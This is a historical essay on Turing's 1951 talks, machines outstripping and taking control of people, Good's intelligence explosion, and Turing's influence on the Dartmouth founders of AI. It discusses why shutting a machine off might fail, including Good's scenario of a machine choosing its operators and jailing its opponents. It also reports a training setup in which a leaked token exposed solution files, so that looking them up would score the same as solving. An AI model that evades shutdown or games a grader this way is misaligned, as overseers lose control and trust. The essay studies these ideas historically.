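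Turing also imagined a teacher who was present from the beginning. In pretraining nobody corrects the model or answers it, so in his terms the stage is closer to "other experience" than to education. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) make the related criticism that developers give a model broad abilities first and strengthen its good behaviour later, leaving that behaviour easy to undo. They support model raising, a proposal to teach values from the first token of training, using texts written as personal experience and arranged in a suitable order. They would add explicit rules that a program can check, which recall Turing's built-in imperatives. In their example, protecting life ranks above telling the truth, so the program rates a lie that hides someone from an attacker as the better action. The program only ranks actions that someone has already labelled as dangerous, dishonest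 and so on, and it provides no evidence that a model raised this way would behave better.

Proudfoot looks for Turing's successors among robots that learn as infants do, by reaching for objects, imitating adults and following their gaze. This is closer than pretraining to Turing's idea of teaching a machine by pointing at things and naming them. But Turing also described a machine without limbs that learned through a keyboard, and a language model is more like that machine.

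Turing's remark that a teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" fits present models well. Drechsler and Plump see it as describing a central difficulty of modern machine learning. A teacher who sees only results may also reward the wrong thing. While training K2-Horizon, the developers gave its practice environments an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. By mistake, the token also gave access to the developers' private files, where the model could find solutions to its tasks. If graded only on the right answer, the model would have received the same score whether it looked up the solution or worked it out.

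## The 1951 talks: why a computer could be a brain, and what would follow

In 1951 Turing took his case beyond the readers of a philosophy journal, with a talk on BBC radio on 15 May and another at about the same time to the '51 Society in Manchester. On the radio he argued that a suitably programmed computer would deserve to be called a brain. In both talks he considered what might happen if machines became more intelligent than people.

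According to IEEE Spectrum, BBC producer Archibald Clow met Turing in 1950, noticed "a definite hesitation in his speech" and advised against using him. Clow also found him reluctant to talk about the ideas in his *Mind* paper, and suspected that a bad reception had made him cautious. Christopher Holme, a senior colleague, disagreed and wanted Turing to have every chance to develop his argument, in more than one talk if necessary.

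Turing's broadcast was the third of five by British computer pioneers on the Third Programme, the BBC's network for serious music, literature and ideas. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, estimates from surveys of the period that a typical programme on the network had about 90,000 listeners. Douglas Hartree opened the series by warning that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". Max Newman had reservations about this but did not discuss the subject. Jones observes that, except in Turing's talk, the series repeatedly reassured listeners that computers were not electronic brains.

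### From universality to brains

Turing's talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, contains an argument that runs as follows:

1. A digital computer can imitate any machine that takes in data and later prints out results. It only needs a program for calculating what the other machine would print.
2. A brain is a machine of this kind, and its behaviour is in principle predictable by calculation.
3. A computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program would therefore behave like a brain.
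4. If a machine deserves to be called a brain, so does a computer that imitates it.

The opening claim comes from Turing's work on the universal machine. He limited it, saying that a computer could replace any rival calculating machine but not a bulldozer, a steam engine or a telescope. His claim about brains was conditional, "if it is accepted that real brains" are a sort of machine, and he agreed that people could reasonably challenge several of his assumptions.

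One of Turing's assumptions was that a brain's behaviour could be predicted, at least in principle. Nobody knew how to do the calculation, and the astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics made it impossible, because some physical events have no definite outcome in advance. Turing reported this objection without answering it. If Eddington was right, no computer could predict everything a particular person will do. But a computer with a random element might still behave as some person could have behaved, which is all that imitating a brain in general requires. A random element would not meet Roger Penrose's objection that the brain depends on processes no computer can reproduce.

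Turing also assumed that the computer would have enough storage and speed. He thought existing computers might be fast enough, but that imitating a brain would probably take a machine "at least a hundred times as large" as the one at Manchester. That would be about 16.5 million binary digits, based on the figure he gave for the Manchester computer in 1950. This was a low minimum, since he had wanted sixty times that for the imitation game.

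Imitating a more complicated brain would take a larger computer but not a more complicated one, because all the extra complexity would go into the program. Turing compared this to two men writing their autobiographies. The one who has had a much more eventful life needs more paper and has to think harder about what to say. Turing said that programming a computer to behave like a brain was like trying to write a book about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island. The author cannot get enough paper and would not know what to write on it anyway.

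He therefore fully agreed with what he thought was the wisest criticism of the phrase "electronic brain", that nobody yet knew how to write the program. In a letter that year, quoted in *Passed the Turing Test*, he called the gap between machine and brain "largely a quantitative matter", but added that people might have enough capacity and "just won't find an appropriate programme". On the radio he said he was inclined to believe they would find one, by a process closely related to teaching.

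The American philosopher John Searle attacked the last step of the argument in 1980. He argued that even a perfect simulation of a mind would not be a mind, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anything wet. Turing had already accepted that a computer calculating what a bulldozer would do moves no earth. But a computer that imitates a desk calculator really adds, so some imitations do the same thing as the original. Searle and Turing disagree about whether thinking is more like adding or more like moving earth, and the theorem about universal machines cannot settle that question.

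Turing's wording slightly obscures the difficulty. He said that a computer imitating a machine that was a brain would "also be a brain", but in the next sentence, about real brains, he said only that the computer would "behave like a brain". Jones notes that Turing also treated imitating a brain as roughly the same as thinking, calling the second expression briefer "if less accurate". Martin Armstrong objected to this in the BBC's magazine *The Listener*, in the only review of the talk that Jones could find. He thought the idea of a thinking machine misused words, and wrote that it defined thought as a mechanical process without saying so.

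### Free will

To behave like a brain, a machine would seem to need free will, yet a program completely determines what a computer does. Turing saw two possibilities. The feeling of free will may be an illusion, or people may really have free will although nothing in their behaviour shows it. In the second case, a machine that imitated a man perfectly would still be "a mere sham". He did not know how anyone could decide between them.

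In either case, he said, the machine must appear to have free will. Its designer could make its behaviour depend on something nobody knows how to predict, such as a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. Turing thought this was unnecessary, because it is easy to build a machine that seems random to anyone who does not know its construction. His small program at Manchester, whose replies he had defied anyone to predict, was an example.

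This deals only with appearances. Turing did not suggest that a roulette wheel would give a machine free will, and he said that a random element did not solve the main problem of finding the program. In 1950 he had told Jefferson that anyone who refused to judge a machine's thinking by its behaviour risked having to doubt other people's minds as well. But in his radio remark about a sham, he conceded to his critics that people might have free will that their behaviour could never reveal and that a perfect imitation would lack. Searle makes much the same point about understanding.

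### Machines that outstrip people

Near the end of the broadcast, Turing turned to what he called irrational arguments. He believed many people opposed the idea of a thinking machine simply because they did not like it, and he could see why. If a machine could think, it might do so more intelligently than people, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines under control, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

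Turing compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us. Hardly anyone disputes that they could in theory, he said, but people have lived with them for so long without their becoming much more intelligent that nobody worries about it. He thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote", and certainly something that "can give us anxiety".

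In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, his talk to the '51 Society, Turing described a machine that learns from experience, then asked the audience to assume "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines were possible. He expected religious opposition, and more from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He said the intellectuals were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand the machines and keep up with them. Once machines had begun to think, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could talk to each other "to sharpen their wits". People would therefore have to expect the machines "to take control" at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

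Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) is about an imaginary country whose people destroyed their machines after one of their scholars persuaded them that machines were evolving and would eventually supplant them. Butler had published the idea nine years earlier in an article, *Darwin among the Machines* (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). In it he predicted that machines would come to "hold the real supremacy over the world", and urged people to declare war on them at once. Turing's mother remembered that he was particularly fond of the novel, and he listed its chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper.

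Turing explained why machines might keep improving. Machines that did not die would never have to repeat the twenty years of education that a person needs, and they could learn from each other without human teachers. But he did not explain why more intelligent machines would take control. They would need a reason to want it, or people would have to hand it over. In Butler's novel, the scholar argues that people are becoming so dependent on machines that their servants are gradually becoming their masters. Turing may have had this in mind when he cited the book, but he said nothing more about it.

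His dates are also hard to reconcile. In the same broadcast he repeated his forecast that machines would probably converse convincingly by the end of the century. If such machines were thinking, and would soon outstrip people, the danger should have been only decades away, and a thousand years was a very cautious limit. Turing may have been allowing for the chance that nobody would find the program. He may also have believed that a machine could converse convincingly long before it could outthink everyone.

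### A joke, a forecast or a warning

Turing joked so often that his readers disagree about how seriously he meant all this. A Cambridge contemporary, Denis Williams, recalled that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". Ball's *Was the Turing test always meaningless?* quotes the literary scholar Sarah Dillon, who thinks he was "kidding quite a lot of the time" in the 1950 paper and urges caution about what people take from it. In 2004, Copeland called the vision of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff".

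*Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, presents the remarks as satire. Newspapers in the late 1940s and early 1950s had predicted that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control", and found the pilot version of the ACE nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. Others made extravagant promises. Maurice Wilkes, who built the EDSAC computer at Cambridge, thought it might even solve philosophical problems too complicated for people. On this reading, Turing made fun of both sides and cited *Erewhon* to signal irony.

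The evidence does not support such a simple account. The essay uses the reference to *Erewhon* to show that Turing's remark about pigs and rats was ironic, but he made that remark on the radio and mentioned the novel only in his Manchester talk. The essay also quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" and leaves out the rest of the phrase, "but not astronomically remote". Turing meant the full sentence to make listeners take the possibility more seriously.

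Gonçalves thinks the humour had a serious purpose. In *Passed the Turing Test* he describes Turing's vision as partly a warning against people's belief in their own importance and their dominant place in nature. He points to a letter in which Turing called intelligent machines "another species of the thinking genus". He also thinks that Turing feared people in powerful positions would undermine the machines to protect themselves, and that Turing wanted automation to affect everyone equally.

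This explains some of the remarks very well. Turing mocked intellectuals in both 1947 and 1951, and he does not seem to have been troubled by the prospect of people feeling "greatly humbled". But Gonçalves goes too far when he places Turing close to the idea of nationalising the wealth that intelligent machines create. Turing said that machines might replace the "masters" as well as the "servants", but in these talks he did not discuss who should own the machines or share in what they produced.

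The passage about taking control is best read as a conditional forecast. Turing gave reasons for what would follow if machines became intelligent, without claiming that they certainly would, and those reasons make sense without the jokes. He had treated the subject similarly in 1948, when he called it "indisputable" that another species could in theory supersede people.

Turing proposed no precautions and did not suggest stopping the research, so this was hardly a warning in the modern sense. He mentioned turning off the power only to say that people would feel humbled even if that worked. At the end of the broadcast he refused to offer the usual "grain of comfort" that machines could never imitate some particular human quality. He hoped nobody would put much effort into giving machines human bodies, because he thought the results would be as unpleasant as artificial flowers. But he believed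 that trying to make a thinking machine would greatly help people find out how they themselves think.

### Good and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, gave a more definite reason why machines might surpass people. In a 1959 essay that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that people could put a sufficiently good machine to work "designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would follow. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) developed the idea into the argument that later writers usually cite.

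Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

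Turing's machines improve by learning, talking to each other and not dying. He had suggested that they might discover better rules for making their own choices, but he did not describe machines that design their successors. Good's argument is stronger because each improvement makes the next one easier. But it still assumes that the machines' ability to find better designs grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them.

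Good also answered B. V. Bowden, the editor of the book that contained Turing's chess essay. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good replied, without giving a calculation, that if anyone could build such a machine, an ultraintelligent one could probably be built for twice the money.

Turing may well have influenced Good in conversation, but nobody has shown that the central idea of Good's argument was Turing's. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports that the two men discussed intelligent machines at Bletchley Park, and Turing's Manchester talk first appeared in print in 1959, the year of Good's earlier essay. But Good said in a 1996 interview that studying artificial neural networks had moved him to write the 1965 paper, and that paper's opening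 summary names the psychologist Donald Hebb. Barrat himself sees no direct link between Bletchley Park and the intelligence explosion.

Good did differ from Turing on the need for precautions. The 1965 paper begins by declaring that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Yet by 1970 he was proposing an association to study the consequences, and he hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's assistant, he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

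Turing had mentioned turning off the power in half a sentence and assumed for the sake of argument that it would work. Good also explained in 1970 why it might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and advise paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed and then imprisoned. Good concluded that people should watch the machines' "motivation", as they do with politicians.

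### How later writers have used the talks

In Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*, Sir John Dermot Turing makes a different objection to the switch. He argues that a machine that can communicate with other computers could spread around the world, so there would be no single plug to pull. This is a reasonable objection to relying on one switch, although a program that needs a lot of specialised hardware could not run just anywhere. The article then quotes Alan Turing's sentence about machines taking control, which makes it seem that uncle and nephew were giving the same warning.

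Muehlhauser's timeline of ideas about catastrophic risk from AI includes the Manchester talk as an early statement that machines might take over soon after becoming intelligent. This fairly describes what was new in the talk, since Butler had expected the change to take ages. But its quotation omits the reference to *Erewhon* and Turing's request to assume, for the sake of argument, that such machines were possible, so a conditional remark in a playful talk looks like a flat prediction.

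People who think the risk is exaggerated have been just as selective. The Oxford University Press essay calls Turing "a voice of sanity" and relies on his 1952 estimate that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine could pass his test with no questions barred. It concludes that progress since then gave no reason to doubt him, and that the time to plan for disaster or paradise "is far off, if it ever comes at all". Language models have since passed shorter and easier versions of the test than Turing's, so the essay's argument from slow progress no longer works.

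## What the founders of AI took from Turing, 1950 to 1963

In 1955 four American researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer study of "artificial intelligence". Turing had died the year before, and only two of his writings on the subject, the *Mind* article and the chess essay, were available to them in print. Much of the evidence that he influenced them comes from statements they made decades later, when he was famous, so the date of each statement matters.

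### The Dartmouth proposal

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) outlined a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1956. John McCarthy, who taught mathematics at Dartmouth, wrote it with Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who managed research at IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected significant progress on at least one of these aims in one summer.

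The 1955 Dartmouth proposal uses Turing's name only in the phrase "Turing machines", in its notes on Shannon's and McCarthy's earlier work. It mentions neither his 1950 paper nor the imitation game, but several of its ideas resemble his.

| In the Dartmouth proposal | In Turing |
|---|---|
| A computer can simulate any machine that can do a job | The universal machine (1936) |
| The main obstacle is writing the programs, not the size of the machines | The same judgement (1950) |
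| Trial and error alone will not produce complicated behaviour | Rewards and punishments can be only part of teaching (1950) |
| Creative thinking may need some randomness | A learning machine should have a random element (1950) |
| Trying all possible answers in order is inefficient | The same point about search (1948) |

The first idea goes back to Turing, though by 1955 it was common knowledge among people who studied the theory of computing. Anyone thinking hard about the subject might work out the others. Turing described the last in a report that nobody published until 1968, so the proposers almost certainly reached it without him.

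The research plans attached to the proposal show where some of these ideas did come from. Minsky warned that a machine trained by trial and error would advance only by "painfully slow steps" unless it could form abstractions from what it sensed. He hoped to design one that built a model of its surroundings and tested solutions in it before acting. Rochester had a similar picture of thinking, which he credited to the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik. In 1943 Craik had suggested that the brain constructs little engines that simulate the outside world to predict the results of an action. Rochester thought that originality begins when these predictions fail and the thinker has to alter the engine, partly at random. But he thought pure chance would not work, because a computer that executed a random number as an instruction once in every 10,000 steps would probably produce chaos. He also cited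 the American psychologist Karl Lashley and the Canadian Donald Hebb.

### McCulloch, von Neumann, Wiener and Ashby

The proposal listed several people who had worked on networks of neurons, including Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark. McCulloch and Pitts had drawn on Turing's 1936 paper for their networks of 1943. Shannon wanted to continue John von Neumann's research on how to compute reliably with unreliable parts. Von Neumann, a mathematician at Princeton, had used units that perform the NAND operation, as Turing had in his unpublished networks.

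The proposal leaves out Norbert Wiener, although his book *Cybernetics* (1948) had made the comparison of brains and machines famous. According to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, McCarthy did not want to have Wiener "as guru" or argue with him. The proposers all knew Wiener's work, so leaving out Turing would not show that they didn't know his.

W. Ross Ashby, the psychiatrist whom Turing had advised in 1946 to experiment on the ACE, was on McCarthy's mailing list for the project. Minsky later praised Ashby's discussion of search but doubted the value of his main idea, "ultrastability", which Minsky thought meant little more than searching until something stops the search.

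These people already formed a network. *A Meeting that Missed its Mark* describes a photograph of Ashby, McCulloch, Wiener and Grey Walter, who built the mechanical tortoises, at a 1951 conference in Paris. F. C. Williams of Manchester and John Womersley, who had hired Turing to design the ACE, also attended. An American could therefore have picked up the idea of a thinking machine from several people who had been discussing it for years, even if he had not read Turing.

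### The summer of 1956

McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, described the workshop from memory. He warned that he had not consulted any documents and that the job needed a historian. He remembered asking the foundation for $15,000, but the figure in the proposal is $13,500. The foundation gave $7,500, too late for most people to change their summer plans. Some of those invited never came, and almost all the others stayed only briefly. There was "no real joint work", and people who were already studying AI mostly carried on as before.

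McCarthy recalled that only two groups had results from running programs. Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that learned to play draughts, and Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had the Logic Theorist, which proved elementary theorems in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the others at Dartmouth agreed the Logic Theorist was a remarkable achievement.

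The workshop produced few direct scientific results. Minsky suggested that a program could use a diagram to guide its proofs in geometry, and Herbert Gelernter of IBM had such a program working by 1959. McCarthy took the idea of processing lists of symbols from Newell, Simon and Shaw, and it led him to develop the programming language Lisp. He mentioned no contribution from Turing to any of this. He thought the workshop mattered mainly because it named the subject and drew engineers' attention to it.

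The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that AI was an active field before it had a name, and cites Turing's 1950 paper as an example. One paper is weak evidence of an active field, and the programs that Dietrich Prinz, Christopher Strachey and Anthony Oettinger had running in England by 1952 are better evidence. However, those programs did not lead to a continuous research programme there.

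### Shannon and the letter to Manchester

Shannon is the only one of the four proposers known to have met Turing. They met early in 1943, when Turing spent about two months at Bell Laboratories working on speech encryption. They could not discuss their secret work, and Shannon later recalled that they talked instead about whether a machine could imitate the brain. Shannon visited Turing in Manchester in October 1950, the month the *Mind* article appeared, and Gonçalves thinks Shannon may have taken a copy home. Shannon's 1953 survey "Computers and Automata" cites the article and calls the chapters on machines in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, which Turing had also cited, "disturbingly prophetic".

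By then Shannon and McCarthy were collecting papers for a book, and on 18 May 1953 they wrote to ask Turing for a paper. He declined on 3 June. He had spent two years on the mathematics of morphogenesis, the process by which living things take shape. He expected "to get back to cybernetics very shortly", but he died on 7 June 1954.

The book appeared in 1956 as *Automata Studies*. One section, with papers by Shannon, McCarthy and others, concerns the mathematics of Turing machines. In their preface, which Gonçalves quotes, the editors discussed "the Turing definition of thinking". They liked that it could be applied in practice and involved "no metaphysical notions of consciousness, ego and the like". They objected that a machine could satisfy it by looking up its replies in a table. They also noted that no existing machine could "even make a start" on such a strong criterion.

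This preface is the best evidence from the time that any of the proposers had thought seriously about the 1950 paper. The preface discusses the imitation game, but neither it nor the Dartmouth proposal takes up Turing's plan for a child machine.

Shannon was also the person most likely to have told McCarthy and Minsky about Turing. McCarthy recalled that the two of them spent the summer of 1952 in Shannon's group at Bell Laboratories, less than two years after Shannon's trip to Manchester. Turing's name very likely came up, but no document records what Shannon told them.

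### McCarthy's two accounts of Turing

McCarthy became interested in intelligent machines as a student at the California Institute of Technology, where he heard von Neumann compare the brain with a computer at a symposium in 1948. In his 1987 account he dated his interest to 1949, still before the *Mind* article.

In the same account, McCarthy credited Turing's 1950 paper with the first proposal to use stored-program computers for AI. Yet he said he "didn't think much about using computers until 1955", when a summer job at IBM changed his mind. Two years earlier, he had invited Turing to write for a book he was editing with Shannon, who knew the paper well. If McCarthy had read the paper by then, its argument for programming a computer instead of building a special machine had not persuaded him.

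McCarthy later gave Turing more credit. In *Basic Questions*, he wrote that several people independently began work on intelligent machines after the war and that Turing "may have been the first". He cited Turing's 1947 London lecture, which in 2007 he called "the first scientific discussion of human level machine intelligence". But the lecture was not published until 1986, so it can hardly have influenced what McCarthy did in 1955. In these later statements he was judging who had the idea first, not explaining where he got it himself.

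### Minsky's footnotes

Minsky came to the subject through neural networks. He had built a machine that simulated learning in a network of nerve cells, and he wrote his 1954 doctoral thesis on such networks. His 1961 survey of the field shows more exactly how he used Turing's work.

Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, divided the subject into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Of the 95 numbered references, Newell wrote or co-wrote eight and Turing wrote one. It is the *Mind* article, which Minsky cited from *The World of Mathematics*, a popular American anthology of 1956 that reprinted it as "Can a Machine Think?" (The anthology's editor, James R. Newman, was no relation of Max Newman.)

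Minsky rejected the view that Gödel's theorem proves minds superior to machines. In a footnote on other philosophical objections, he discussed free will, the relation between mind and brain, and the claim that a computer does only what it is told, and he recommended Turing's article for its "very knowledgeable discussion of such matters". In another footnote, he answered the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had argued that we can never fully comprehend our own minds. Minsky replied that a general-purpose machine with enough external storage can answer any question about a description of itself that a larger machine could answer, and he credited this result to Turing.

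Minsky thus used Turing for answers to critics and for the theory of computation. He took his methods from other sources, even those that resemble Turing's. His chapter on search begins with problems whose proposed solutions can be checked systematically. He wrote that all such problems are in one sense trivial, because a machine can try every possibility until one works. In practice this is hopeless, because a complete search of draughts would involve about 10^40 choices of move, and one of chess about 10^120. The machine therefore needs ways to shorten the search. Turing had made much the same argument in 1948, when he predicted that research on machine intelligence would be largely about search.

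Minsky and Turing even agreed on what "intelligence" means. To Minsky it meant little more than the performances "which we happen to respect, but do not understand". Turing had made a similar remark in 1948 about behaviour we can explain and predict. Turing's 1948 report was unpublished, so Minsky could have taken either point from it only if someone had shown him a copy. He and McCarthy had both given papers at a 1958 symposium organised by the National Physical Laboratory, which owned the report, but there is no sign that they heard of it there.

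The Americans differed from Turing on the important question of how much to build into a machine at the start. Minsky said that researchers on neural networks wanted to see how far a machine could get "with a small initial endowment", while those working on artificial intelligence used everything they knew to build the most powerful systems they could. He expected the simple networks never to compete with deliberately designed programs at solving problems. Turing had left open whether a child machine should be very simple or have logic built in. McCarthy's paper at the 1958 symposium was close to the version with built-in logic. It proposed a program that would store facts as sentences, draw conclusions from them, and act whenever a conclusion was an instruction. Turing had described a machine that reasons its way to doing its homework in the same manner. McCarthy certainly knew the *Mind*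 article by then and may have remembered the example, but the likeness alone does not prove it.

Minsky's memory of his survey shows why later testimony needs checking. In an interview he said it had made the field look "pretty serious because it had 300 references", but the article has 95. He was probably thinking of the longer bibliography he published separately soon afterwards.

### Newell, Simon and Samuel

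McCarthy thought that the first continuous work on AI began in 1954 with Newell and Simon, and that Newell deserved to be called the first professional in the subject. For some years Newell and Simon called their work "complex information processing" rather than "artificial intelligence".

The Americans added to Turing's ideas in their reasoning programs. Turing had left rules for choosing the next step in an argument to be supplied by the machine's teacher and its experience. The General Problem Solver, which Newell, Shaw and Simon developed after the Logic Theorist, had such a rule. It compared the current state of the problem with the goal, identified a difference, and looked up in a table which methods reduce differences of that kind.

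Minsky works through an example from logic. The program starts with "S and (if not P, then Q)" and has to derive "(Q or P) and S".

| Expression so far | Difference from the goal | Method applied |
|---|---|---|
| S and (if not P, then Q) | S is on the wrong side | swap the two sides of "and" |
| (if not P, then Q) and S | "if … then" in place of "or" | rewrite "if not P, then Q" as "P or Q" |
| (P or Q) and S | P and Q are in the wrong order | swap the two sides of "or" |
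| (Q or P) and S | none | stop |

A program that tried every rule of logic in turn would reach the same result after many useless steps. The number of steps the method saves depends on the table. If its entries are too vague, the program again has nothing to guide its search.

Newell and Simon did know Turing's work on chess. Their 1958 paper with Shaw on chess programs describes the rules he had carried out by hand, alongside Shannon's proposals and the programs that had since run on computers. They treated him as one of several predecessors whose designs were worth comparing.

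Samuel's debt to Turing was indirect. His draughts program was based on Strachey's, which Turing had encouraged. But in a letter to *Science* in September 1960, prompted by Wiener's warnings about automation, Samuel rejected Turing's conclusion, arguing that machines cannot think because they do only what people instruct them to do. Minsky could name no other leader in the field who opposed the idea of thinking machines so strongly. He answered in a footnote that a programmer does not know everything that will follow from a program, just as a mathematician does not know all the consequences of a set of axioms. Turing had given the same reply to Ada Lovelace's objection ten years earlier, and Minsky's footnote refers readers to him.

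### Whose definition of the AI problem?

Gonçalves argues that "the Turing definition of thinking" gave McCarthy, Minsky and others their definition of the AI problem. His main evidence is a sentence he attributes to the Dartmouth proposal. That sentence defines the problem as getting a machine to do things that "would be called intelligent" if a person did them.

The sentence comes from a mailing list at the end of the complete document, headed "People interested in the artificial intelligence problem". It is not part of the proposal proper, and the reprint of McCarthy and colleagues in *AI Magazine* omits it. The list includes people who had taken part in the workshop or visited it, so McCarthy must have drawn it up in the summer of 1956 or later. This does not weaken Gonçalves's case much, because *Automata Studies* came out in 1956, and so McCarthy had recently been writing about Turing's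 criterion when he wrote his own definition.

But a machine can meet McCarthy's Dartmouth definition without resembling a person, which the imitation game requires. It can also do only one thing, provided that thing would take intelligence in a human being. If a person multiplied two ten-digit numbers in a second, we would call that intelligent, so a machine that does it meets the definition. In the imitation game, the same speed would give the machine away. The definition fits the Logic Theorist and Samuel's program well, but neither could have played the imitation game.

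Both judge a machine by its behaviour. McCarthy need not have learned this from Turing, because American psychologists had been defining mental terms by behaviour for decades. He and Shannon used the psychologists' word, "behavioristic", to describe Turing's proposal.

Gonçalves finds further support in Minsky's later remarks. In 1968 Minsky defined AI as making machines do things "that would require intelligence if done by men". In a 2013 interview he called the Turing test "a joke, sort of", and said Turing never meant it as the way to decide whether a machine was really intelligent. He also paraphrased the test in words close to the Dartmouth definition, which Gonçalves treats as material evidence of a connection. The paraphrase shows that Minsky saw a resemblance 57 years after the workshop, but not that he or McCarthy had derived the definition from the test in 1956.

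Gonçalves has better evidence for his claim that Turing's paper helped the field avoid unproductive arguments about words. In a 1967 textbook, Minsky called it a "brilliant article" and did not repeat its arguments, because he thought they had satisfactorily refuted many of the objections to thinking machines. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman used it in a similar way in *Computers and Thought* (1963), the first major anthology of AI research. They generally chose papers that reported results over those that speculated, but they made an exception for Turing's and put it first. They considered it still "one of the most cogent and thorough discussions" of whether a machine can think, and his test the best yet proposed, though it had flaws. They also remarked that he had written it five years before "concrete developments" began, which dates the start of practical work to about 1955 and leaves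 out the programs that had already run in England.

On this evidence, the American founders of AI arrived at their methods largely without Turing's writings on intelligence. They relied on his theory of computation, as everyone in computing did, and welcomed his replies to the sceptics. His 1950 paper may also have helped McCarthy express the field's aim, as Gonçalves argues, but this remains a reasonable guess.

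### The Ratio Club and Donald Michie

In Britain, people could learn Turing's ideas from Turing himself. In 1949 the neurologist John Bates founded the Ratio Club, a small London dining club for people interested in brains and machines. He excluded professors so that members would talk freely. McCulloch addressed the first meeting that September. Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good soon joined, and in December 1950 Turing gave the club a talk on educating a digital computer.

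Three other members, Ashby, Donald MacKay and Albert Uttley, wrote papers for *Automata Studies*, the book to which Turing was too busy to contribute. Uttley's name is also in the Dartmouth proposal, and Ashby's and MacKay's are on the mailing list. Turing's views could therefore have reached America through them as well as through Shannon. But each was pursuing his own theory of the brain, and Ashby had already ignored Turing's advice to use a computer.

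Tom Kilburn, an engineer at Manchester who had helped build the university's first computer, presented a paper with two colleagues in 1959 on "experiments in machine thinking and learning". Turing's clearest influence, however, was on Donald Michie, who had talked with him about chess and learning machines at Bletchley Park. Michie became a geneticist after the war. Around 1960, without a computer to use, he built a machine from about 300 matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses.

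Each box stood for a position in the game and contained coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. To choose a move, Michie drew a bead at random from the right box. If the machine won, he added to every box he had used three beads of the colour he had drawn from it, and if it lost, he took away the beads he had drawn. Suppose a box holds two red beads and two green ones, and the machine plays red. After a win the box holds five red and two green, so the chance of playing red next time rises from a half to five in seven. After a loss it falls to one in three.

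Michie's machine was trained by reward and punishment, like Turing's P-type machine of 1948, and significantly improved on it. Rewards in the P-type were permanent, but Michie's beads changed only the odds of choosing a move, so if a poor move happened to win one game, later games could make it less likely again.

Michie started a small research group at Edinburgh in 1963, and from 1965 he organised a series of workshops there called *Machine Intelligence*. Americans also attended, and McCarthy published one of his best-known papers in the fourth volume of the proceedings in 1969. Michie printed Turing's 1948 report in the fifth volume.

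## How historians judge the title "father of AI"

Donald Michie knew Turing's ideas because the two men had known each other. Few other people working with computers in the 1960s had met Turing, and many barely recognised his name. In August 1965 a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the leading American society for computer specialists, proposed naming the ACM's national lecture after him but misspelled his name as "Allen M. Turing".

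### From a misspelt name to a feature film

The proposal came from Anthony Oettinger, the society's vice-president, and his colleagues on its programme committee. Oettinger had known Turing and had written the shopping program that ran at Cambridge in 1951. A year later Lewis Clapp, who chaired the awards committee, argued that a prize would improve the ACM's image as a professional society. He suggested calling it the "Von Neuman [sic]" Award or the Turing Award. Bullynck, Daylight and De Mol (2015) quote these records in *Why Did Computer Science Make a Hero Out of Turing?* They guess that the society preferred Turing because people associated von Neumann with hardware, and perhaps with conservative Cold War politics.

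The ACM named the Turing Award after Turing for reasons other than his views on machine intelligence. The few members who cared about him valued him mainly for the universal machine, and the first award went in 1966 to Alan Perlis, a specialist in programming. But the historian Thomas Haigh points out in *Conjoined Twins* (2023) that Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon were among the first eleven winners, which gave AI more winners than any other branch of computing.

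Turing's fame outside computing came later. The British government kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, when some of Turing's own war work also became public. Copeland and Proudfoot note that the full account of Colossus did not come out until 2000. Andrew Hodges published his biography, *Alan Turing: The Enigma*, in 1983, and a reviewer in the *London Review of Books* remarked that before it appeared Turing "was not very well-known". On his website, Hodges credits much of the book's early success to praise in *The New York Times* from Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The biography also described Turing's life as a gay man in a hostile society, which interested many readers who did not care about computers.

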